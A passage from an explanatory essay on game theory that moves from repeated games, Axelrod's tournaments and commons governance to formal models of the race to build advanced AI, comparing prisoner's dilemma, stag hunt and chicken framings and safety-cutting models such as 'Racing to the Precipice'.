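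Patience makes cooperation possible, along with many other outcomes. According to the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than it could secure against the harshest punishment, which here is 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, A could race alone in every third round while both pace in the other two. A would average about 3.7 and B about 2.3, and B would accept this if refusing meant that both raced forever. Racing in every round is also an equilibrium, so the mathematics alone does not determine which outcome patient players will reach. That may depend on a focal point, such as equal treatment, or on the players' history with each other.

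### Axelrod's tournaments

In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a contest to find a good way to play the repeated game. He invited experts to submit computer programs that would play it with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The fourteen entries and a program that chose at random each played 200 rounds against every program, including a copy of itself. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match, compared with 600 for each of two players who always cooperate and 276 for the random program.

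The eight highest-scoring programs were all "nice", which meant they never defected first. Everyone knew that round 200 was the last, so reasoning backward from the final round implied defecting in every round, but the programs that cooperated did best. Axelrod then published his analysis and held a second tournament with 63 programs and games of random length. Tit-for-tat won again. He concluded that it did well because it was nice, retaliated at once, forgave quickly and was easy to understand.

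Later work supports niceness more strongly than it supports tit-for-tat. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, found that two programs that were not nice largely determined the order of the top eight. Against one of them, tit-for-tat scored 597, while six of the other seven nice programs scored between 158 and 309. They then used the original scores to simulate a different format, in which the 15 programs played in three groups of five and the group winners met in a final. Over all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, nice programs won 99.7 per cent of the time, with tit-for-tat winning 11 per cent and the original runner-up 30 per cent.

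Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by the number of opponents each had outscored. Tit-for-tat came last, because it can never outscore an opponent. This criticism is weaker, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma wants a high payoff and need not care whether the opponent gets a higher one.

Mistakes cause tit-for-tat more trouble. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and the two take turns defecting until another accident breaks the cycle. If accidents are rare and equally likely on either side, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four combinations of cooperation and defection. With Axelrod's payoffs, each player then averages 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 from steady cooperation. A government that often misreads its rival's conduct would need a more forgiving rule.

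### Users who govern a commons

People who share a resource face a similar problem, usually with more than two players. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected field studies of users who had managed a shared resource without private owners or the state, though the story of the overgrazed pasture seems to imply that only those two can save it. Villagers in Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, ruled in 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the common pasture than he could feed over the winter. Fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots and moved one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places and had a reason to report anyone who fished out of turn.

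In the successful cases, the users usually helped make the rules and watched each other. They usually punished a first offence lightly, unlike players following a grim trigger strategy. Ostrom also described fisheries whose users failed to agree on limits. Her cases show that self-government can last for centuries, but most involved fairly small communities that could see who was taking too much.

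### What the theory achieved

Arms control is the best candidate for a practical success for game theory. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their defences against each other's missiles. A state able to protect its cities could attack without fear of retaliation, and Jervis names the wish to prevent this as one reason for the agreement. The treaty also spared both governments the expense of systems that might not have worked, so it is hard to say how much it owed to theory.

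Diplomats had reached similar bargains without game theory. In 1922, more than twenty years before von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each gave up some ability to attack in return for greater safety, as Jervis's argument would recommend.

Few officials used the mathematics, and game theory seems to have influenced policy mainly through simple ideas. In his 1980 preface, Schelling recalled a journal editor who made him remove some two-by-two tables for fear of intimidating readers. The praise that pleased him most came from John Strachey, a former British defence minister who was then working on disarmament. Strachey said the book had taught him that conflict and common interest could be inseparable parts of one situation.

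Critics of deterrence theory, such as the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, studied the records of crises and found leaders who did not weigh threats as the models assumed. Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 although its leaders knew that Israel was stronger, because they found the existing situation intolerable. In 1989 Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal replied that crises are a biased sample. When a threat works well, the rival never challenges it, so there is no crisis for a historian to study. This is a good answer to critics who count failures and conclude that deterrence rarely works, but it also makes successes hard to count. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 could be due to deterrence, to luck or to leaders who never wanted to attack.

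Fearon made a more modest claim for formal theory. He said that scholars needed to sort their long list of causes of war into a coherent theory that could guide research, and he did not present private information and commitment problems as new discoveries. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, agreed that Fearon's conditions were necessary for war but denied that they were sufficient. He argued that if leaders fight because of something they cannot know about each other, scholars usually cannot know it beforehand either. He compared explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin landed heads.

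## Is the race to build advanced AI a prisoner's dilemma?

The usual argument in 2026 against slowing AI development is that any company or country that slowed down alone would lose out to its rivals. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes Vice President JD Vance's fear that Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI if they paused to work on safety. According to a commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute, Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. People who argue this way often call the race a prisoner's dilemma.

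If the argument is right, it shows only that racing is better than pacing when the other side races. This is true in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in a stag hunt, where both sides will pace if they trust each other. To tell the two games apart, we need to know whether a developer would still race if it were sure its rival would pace.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the temptation to break out of an AI arms control agreement would be too great, because a country a few months behind might never catch up. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as an example of the view it disputes.

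### Four games from one table

In the basic table, each developer gets 3 if both pace and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. Suppose that racing can also cause a disaster that leaves both with 0, with probability q if one developer races and p if both do. Multiplying each payoff by the chance of avoiding disaster gives a different game for each of these pairs of risks.

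| Risk if one races (q) | Risk if both race (p) | Both pace | Race alone | Pace alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 3 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | 60% | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Stag hunt |
| 30% | 70% | 3 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Chicken |
| 50% | 80% | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Pacing is dominant |

Which game it is depends on two comparisons. If the rival paces, racing is better when 5(1 − q) is more than 3, which means q is below 40 per cent. If the rival races, racing is better when 2(1 − p) is more than 1 − q, which means the second racer cuts the chance of survival by less than half.

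The game is chicken only if the second racer adds much more danger than the first. That cannot happen if each racer causes a disaster independently with probability q. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma for q below 40 per cent and a stag hunt for q between 40 and 50 per cent. Above 50 per cent, pacing would be the dominant strategy. To produce a game of chicken, the racers would have to make each other more dangerous, for instance by skipping tests in response to each other's releases.

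The value of the outcomes matters as much as the risk. If racing alone were worth 50 instead of 5, it would be the better reply to a pacing rival until q reached 94 per cent. In the table, a disaster is worth 0, only slightly less than being left behind, which is worth 1. With risks of 10 and 20 per cent, lowering the value of a disaster to −10 turns the prisoner's dilemma into chicken, and lowering it to −20 makes pacing dominant. Two people who agree on every fact about the technology can therefore disagree about which game is being played if they differ on how bad a disaster would be.

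### The formal case for the dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American research institute RAND, models a race between two equal countries. Each country chooses between a baseline speed and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country gets a payoff of A and the other gets B, which includes what it gains from using the winner's technology. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which stands for risks such as loss of control, new weapons or war.

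A country that accelerates while its rival does not raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if it is smaller. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the gain is 20, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 20 and a stag hunt when c is above 20.

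| Shared cost c | Both pace | Race alone | Pace alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 | Stag hunt |

In the second row, a country should pace only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pace. In general, that probability must exceed the gain divided by c. A larger shared cost therefore lowers the probability required, but no cost is large enough to make a country pace when it is certain that its rival will race.

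This last result depends on the assumption that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Under that assumption, once the rival has accelerated, accelerating too adds no further cost, so a country might as well do it. Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken as unrealistic, but their model excludes it because the cost is fixed. If the cost were 15 when one country accelerated and 40 when both did, a country would get 65 for accelerating alone, 60 when both paced, 25 for pacing alone and 20 when both accelerated. Those payoffs make the game chicken. They list the fixed cost among the assumptions that future work might change.

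In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and in every round without AGI they earn something from weaker systems. Suppose these interim payoffs are the 5, 3, 2 and 1 of the basic table, and c is 10, so that a single round in which AGI was certain to arrive would be a prisoner's dilemma. If one country races, both race from then on. When AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, pacing is worth 87 to each country and cheating about 73, so pacing can last. When the chance is 50%, pacing is worth 63 and cheating 63.5, so pacing breaks down. A country that thinks AGI is close has more to gain from suddenly racing and expects fewer rounds of retaliation. The threat of retaliation also works only if each country can tell when the other has sped up.

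The RAND study's title overstates its result. Abraham and colleagues find a prisoner's dilemma if the United States and China both think the gain from being first outweighs the risk, but they don't estimate the gain or the risk. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

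### When a state would choose to pause

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states compete to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically valuable work. A safe win is worth 1, and each state loses C in a catastrophe, where C can be greater than 1. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused to work on safety.

Suppose two equally capable states each get nothing if the other wins safely, and a racer beats a pausing rival 82 per cent of the time, as under one of their settings. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so pausing is worth 0.5 to each. Racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is less than 0.5 when C is above about 1.6, so a state that expects its rival to pause will then pause too.

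If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15C, where C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win. The pausing state still wins 18 per cent of the time, and no catastrophe follows when it does. Racing is worth 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C, so pausing is better when C is above about 8.9. Both states therefore race if C is below 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9. In between, the game is a stag hunt. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of winning, the two thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

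The outcome can differ when one state has a lead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states moved at the same speed. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader is likely to win anyway and wants to do so safely. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, and at these values of C it accepts the added danger.

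Roussel and colleagues make pausing very attractive, though, because even when both states pause, one of them ends up with a superintelligence that is certain to be safe. If a pause only delayed the same danger, it would be worth less, and C would have to be higher before either state chose it. They describe their uncertainty parameter as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas it only makes the contest more random, and one state always wins.

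They also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. A 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and later that year 28 countries signed a declaration raising concerns about catastrophic risks. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. The letter and declaration are evidence that concern has spread, but not of how leaders would weigh a catastrophe against a win, which the thresholds depend on. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, also quoted by Lawfare, has said that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

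### How likely must a disaster be?

The LessWrong essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued earlier in 2026 that the logic of nuclear deterrence does not apply to AGI. A country can build nuclear weapons and hold them in reserve, but people who fear AGI think building it is the same as using it. A country that discovers too late that its rival has built AGI cannot retaliate. Ash concluded that an agreement could hold only if the chance of disaster were well above 50 per cent.

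In the essay's model, both sides get 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. The winner of a safe race gains W, and the loser loses W. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. With probability d, the winner loses control of its system and both sides get D, a large negative number. Racing against a rival that has paused is worth (1 − d)W + dD. When d is greater than W/(W + |D|), this value is below 0 and the game is a stag hunt.

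Ash's figure of 50 per cent is therefore correct only if a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if a disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more, according to the essay, so by their own estimates they could already be in a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, neither side would need the ability to retaliate, because neither would want to race if it knew its rival had paused.

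The essay acknowledges that the difficulty is knowing that the rival has paused. When the probability of disaster is just above the threshold, each side must be almost certain that the other will pause. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and its probability is 15 per cent, a side should pause only if it is at least 63 per cent sure that the other will. If the probability is 20 per cent, it needs to be about 44 per cent sure. Ash's warning that a rival may build in secret still applies to this game, because that possibility gives each side a reason to doubt the other.

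Readers of the essay questioned its payoffs. One argued that winning might be as good as a disaster would be bad, since the winner could shape the whole future by its own values. The same reader suggested that a leader might also hope superintelligence would save them from dying of old age. A leader who believed either would prefer to pause only if the chance of disaster were much higher. Losing might also be less bad than it is in the model if the rival shared most of one's values. That would not move the threshold between the two games, but the author conceded that at very low risks it could make the game a deadlock, in which both sides prefer a race to a mutual pause.

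Another exchange concerned a game in which any attempt to build the technology destroys everyone. The author answered that if the loser's system could also cause a disaster, pausing would be the only equilibrium over a wide range of risks. The essay excludes this possibility by assuming that the first superintelligence can stop any later one. Suppose instead that each of two racers had the same independent chance of causing a disaster, and that a disaster were nine times as bad as winning is good. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma if that chance were below 10 per cent, and a stag hunt if it were between 10 and about 11 per cent. Above that, each side would do best to pause even if its rival raced.

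The RAND study and the essay disagree in their titles, but their models have the same structure. Both assume that one racer causes as much danger as two, and therefore conclude that only the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are plausible games. Neither gives evidence for that assumption. Whether it is true depends on whether the first developer to succeed could prevent everyone else from finishing.

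The value of winning the race may also be linked to its risk. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. This belief is the main reason for the United States to race, but it also gives other great powers a reason to go to war before the United States succeeds. Anyone who raises their estimate of the value of winning on these grounds should therefore raise their estimate of the risk too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt.

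### What makes cooperation likelier

Companies may also be able to change the game they are in. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that help companies cooperate on safety. Companies cooperate in this sense when each keeps investing an acceptable amount in safety, even if they compete in other ways.

One factor is trust that the others will cooperate. Each of the other four changes one payoff in the table: a larger shared gain from cooperation, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that defects alone, and a larger shared loss when everyone defects.

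In the basic table, trust alone changes nothing, because racing is the dominant strategy. Reducing the payoff for racing alone from 5 to less than 3 turns the game into a stag hunt, where trust does matter. Reducing the payoff when both race from 2 to less than 1 turns it into a game of chicken, in which one developer still races.

Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem as one in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party believes it should defect, given what it expects the others to do. This definition is broader than that of a prisoner's dilemma, since it also covers a stag hunt with too little trust. People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma may often mean only that it is a collective action problem in this broader sense. The difference matters because assurances that others will cooperate can resolve such a stag hunt but not a prisoner's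 dilemma.

A developer that races while others hold back may gain less than it expects. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies have found that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Drug companies also profit from being early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive for their makers. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex system is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

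They do not believe that companies care only about profit, but they assume it to see how bad things could get. They warn that this assumption can be self-fulfilling, because a company that expects its rivals to care only about profit will also expect them to cut back on safety.

### Can talk of a race create one?

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the danger of an actual race from the danger of describing AI development as one, and suggested looking for descriptions that would encourage collaboration. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) went further. It argued that the perception of a race could push all countries to deploy unsafe systems, and that falling behind was not the real danger for any of them.

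In a stag hunt, talk of a race can cause one even if everyone is rational. With the risks of 50 and 60 per cent in this section's first table, a developer should pace if it thinks its rival is more than 37.5 per cent likely to pace. If speeches about a race lower its estimate from 50 to 30 per cent, it will race, although nothing about the technology or the rival has changed. The rival will then see it racing and have good reason to race too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same speeches would make no difference unless they changed the payoffs, perhaps by making victory a matter of national prestige.

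American officials have talked about a race for years. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, and in September 2026 Donald Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, American leaders may be underestimating the chance that China would pace its AI development rather than race.

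Better information about China's intentions would help only if American leaders believed they were in a stag hunt. Each player acts on the payoffs it believes it faces. Suppose an optimistic developer puts the risk of disaster at 10 per cent if one developer races and 20 per cent if both do, while a pessimistic one puts these risks at 50 and 60 per cent. The optimist thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and races. The pessimist would prefer that both paced, but against a racing rival it expects a payoff of 0.8 from racing and 0.5 from pacing, so it races too. Convincing only the pessimist that the danger is real would change nothing, because it already believes that. If the pessimist put the risk with two racers at 80 per cent, it would pace, but the optimist would still race and expect its highest possible payoff.

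Specialists also disagree. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable, while Katzke and Futerman think a race would make war between them more likely. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires the United States and China to agree on the risks and to know that they agree.

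Suppose both developers are in fact pessimists who put the risks at 50 and 60 per cent, but each thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the other is an optimist who will race regardless. Each then sees at most a 30 per cent chance that the other will pace, which is below the 37.5 per cent it requires to do the same. Both race, accepting what they believe is a 60 per cent chance of disaster, although both would have been willing to pace if each had known the other's beliefs.

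## Why would a developer that fears a disaster still cut safety?

Real developers can give up a little safety or nearly all of it, rather than only choosing between racing and pacing. They decide how many weeks to spend on tests and how many researchers to keep on safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice, which several later models of AI competition extend.

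"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which depends on things like its talent and money. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

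Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. No outcome is worse than a disaster, so every team has reason to fear one.

### How much safety the leader gives up

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If both took full precautions, the leader would win and there would be no disaster. But the second team could then overtake the leader by cutting its own safety by slightly more than D.

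If the leader's safety is s, the second team can win with a safety level just below s − D, which is also roughly what winning would be worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

s − D = (1 − e)s, which gives s = D/e.

The leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, D/e, or 1 if D is larger than e. With more safety than this, the second team would overtake it, and with less, it would run extra risk for no benefit. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Reducing the enmity to 0.5 raises its safety to 0.4 and lowers the chance of disaster to 60 per cent.

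The leader wins whether both teams cut safety or both take full precautions. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's payoff is 0.4 and the second team's is 0.2 when both cut safety, compared with 1 and 0.5 when both take full precautions. The leader fears the disaster as much as anyone, but it still cuts safety because it would lose if only the second team made cuts.

Enmity can come from what a team stands to lose as well as from hatred of its rivals. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out that a team may mind losing less because the first mover's advantage is small, and they show that an agreement to share the winnings would lower enmity in the same way.

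These percentages follow from the chosen values of D and e, so they are not forecasts. But Rendall and colleagues think officials in a future race could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was lagging behind a rival.

One objection is that safety work does not always slow a developer down. For example, a system that reliably follows instructions may sell better. If full safety slowed a team half as much as the model assumes, the leader's safety would be 2D/e, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 60 per cent. No team would cut safety work that did not slow it down, so the model explains only why developers would neglect precautions that delay them. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest favouring technical approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks.

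### Why knowing more can be more dangerous

Teams may not know how capable their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Full safety always takes one point off a team's score, so capability matters more than cutting safety when µ is high. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. When µ is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

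| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

If two teams with an enmity of 1 know nothing about capabilities and both take full precautions, neither gains by cutting safety. A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 per cent. But a tenth of its wins would then end in disaster, so its expected payoff falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49.

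If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at c/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where c is its capability, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety of 0.8, and one with 0.4 chooses 0.2. Weak teams take the largest risks because they expect to lose otherwise. But a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker, so a very dangerous winner is fairly rare.

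Suppose the two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.5. If each knows only its own capability, the winner's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If they also know each other's, the leader knows it is ahead by only 0.1, so it cuts its safety to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent. Knowing each other's capabilities has the opposite effect if the second team's is only 0.4. The leader then knows it can take full precautions and still win, and the chance of disaster falls from 20 per cent to zero.

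On average, knowing every team's capability does more harm in close races than good in lopsided ones. This holds for all the values in the table, though only barely with five teams. When capability matters little and enmity is low, however, disaster can be less likely if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. With two teams, a µ of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent if they know everyone's. It is lowest, at 50 per cent, if they know no team's capability, including their own.

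In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers knew almost nothing, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. By 2026, anyone can compare released systems but not those still in development, so developers know a good deal about their rivals but not everything. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should keep their knowledge private when capability matters a lot or enmity is high, but add that secrecy can prevent the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

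### More teams

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. When teams know everyone's capability, the risk depends on the gap between the two most capable, which averages µ/(n + 1). With a µ of 2, that gap is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five, so with five teams the leader usually has a smaller lead to give up for safety. When teams know no one's capability, each of five teams expects to win only a fifth of the time. A team's own safety matters only if it wins, so each has less to lose by cutting safety.

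The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. When µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five. The chance is lower with five because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

All these figures assume that an extra team arrives with its own talent and money. If it instead took researchers and chips from the other teams, as in models where developers share a fixed pool of resources, it would also change those teams' capabilities.

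### What changes when luck matters

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, so when two teams are nearly level, a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Real research is less predictable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the rest of the model but lets luck affect which of two states wins. A state whose score is higher by k has odds of winning of exp(mk) to 1, where m measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if it is 5, and 88 per cent if it is 10. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

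When two states know they are equally capable, their equilibrium safety is 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity (e) is 1, safety is 0.2 when m is 10, 0.4 when m is 5, and 1 when m is 2 or less. Without luck, neither state would take any precautions. Luck leads them to take some because states will not give up much safety for a small improvement in their odds.

When enmity is below 1, the earlier derivation allows several equilibria, and the leader's safety equals D/e only in the safest one. A second team that is bound to lose gives up nothing by taking no precautions, and if it takes none, the safety of a leader with a lead of 0.2 has to be 0.2 instead of 0.4. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that adding luck to the model resolves this ambiguity. As luck shrinks to nothing, the leader's safety approaches D/e, because a second team with even a slim chance of winning has a reason to take some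 care.

When the model includes luck, knowing a rival's capability can be safer than not knowing it. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, open information is riskier than private information when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. When information is open, most of the danger comes from close races, and states in those races quickly become more careful once a small cut in safety no longer decides the outcome. When information is private, the danger comes from states that know they are weak, which keep taking risks because a little luck hardly changes their chances at first. Whatever the value of m, the danger is never greater when states know no one's capability than when each state knows only its own.

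The two papers disagree because one assumes that the better team always wins. Roussel and colleagues also found that moderate randomness made a pause rational under a wider range of conditions.

The value of m for AI is difficult to quantify, as Emery-Xu and colleagues concede. They expect m to be low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when a new technology is a version of an existing one. Developers in 2026 put much of their effort into improving systems they have already built, which suggests that m is high. If so, the warning about open information may still hold.

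### Evidence from earlier races

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the first atomic bomb to illustrate the effect of a rising m. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States and Britain were much more confident that a bomb was possible. The Americans hid their results and went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was very unlikely, but some of them kept worrying until after the test. The case fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which made a German victory in the race look worse. Higher enmity could therefore also explain the change.

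The missile race of the 1950s has been used as an example of secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated the size of their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up rather than give up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. But the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, so its mistaken belief that it was behind can't explain most of the build-up. The number of missiles is also a poor measure of how much safety a country gave up to build them.

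The cases are better evidence about how enmity affects risk-taking. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have accepted less risk in building the bomb if its rival had been Britain instead of Germany. They also expect that even bitter rivals would not take great risks to build a slightly better fighter jet, because losing that race would do little harm.

### If the loser is dangerous too

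The model so far counts only the winner's precautions, because only the winner uses the technology. But a developer that finishes second in an AI race may still have run dangerous experiments. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also consider a version in which the chance of disaster depends on both states' precautions. If the two sets of precautions count equally, enmity is 1, and neither state knows its capability, then each state takes half as much care as it would if only the winner's precautions counted, unless the race was so mild that both would have been fully safe.

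This happens because a state's precautions slow it down as much as before but now do only half as much to protect its prize. The original model is therefore too optimistic, because it assumes that only the winner is dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a state takes less care when its rival is less concerned about a disaster than it is.

### Can developers react to each other?

Each team in these models chooses its level of safety only once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the same result gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts. However, such teams can also respond to each other's restraint.

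*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop. Each sees immediately when the other stops. A firm whose rival has stopped will continue as long as further progress raises its profits by a larger percentage than the risk of disaster it adds. If another month of work would raise profits by 3 per cent, the firm continues when that month adds a 2 per cent risk of disaster and stops when it adds 4 per cent. Once the risk is that high, both firms stop, because each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too.

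The firms may still have gone much further than a monopolist would, but open information helps them in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm learns what its rival does in time to respond. Open information usually made things worse in the one-shot model, where teams learn how capable their rivals are but cannot respond to what those rivals do about safety.

### Why a larger disaster may not delay deployment

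Developers also have to decide when to release a dangerous system. Finance theorists usually expect a firm to delay an irreversible investment when the outcome is very uncertain, because the firm can learn more by waiting. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) examines why the United States and China seem to be speeding up instead.

In Tan's model, a player that deploys AGI first pays a cost I. With probability p the system is safe and the player gains V. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player H, including the one that did not deploy. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

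first: pV − (1 − p)H − I

second: −(1 − p)H.

The expected harm from a disaster, (1 − p)H, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Being first is better by pV − I, no matter how large H is.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, p is 0.8 and H is 500. The first player expects to lose 30 and the second expects to lose 100, so each would rather be first. If H were 5,000, they would expect to lose 930 and 1,000, and being first would still be better by 70. With the original H, the first player would avoid an expected loss only if V were at least 137.5, but each player would rather be first whenever V is above 12.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect a loss.

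Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds back may avoid a war, so the harm does not cancel out when the state compares its options. In Tan's AGI race, waiting offers no such protection, because the rival will deploy instead.

The argument depends on that last assumption. If neither player deploys, neither loses anything. Suppose that when both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first. The original numbers then give these payoffs for the whole game, with A's listed first.

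| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −30 |
| **A deploys** | −30, −100 | −65, −65 |

This is a stag hunt, in which each player should wait if it is more than 54 per cent confident that the other will wait. If H rises to 5,000, that threshold falls to about 4 per cent. As in the model by Abraham and colleagues, a larger disaster lowers the threshold but never to zero.

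Tan argues that a "warning shot", a smaller accident that showed how bad a disaster could be, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. This is true only if each player is sure the other will deploy regardless. Otherwise, an accident that convinced both players that the harm from a disaster (H) was larger than they had thought could make both wait, even without new rules.

The harm also cancels only if the rival's system would be exactly as safe as one's own. If the rival's system would be safe with probability r, being first is better by

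pV − I + (p − r)H.

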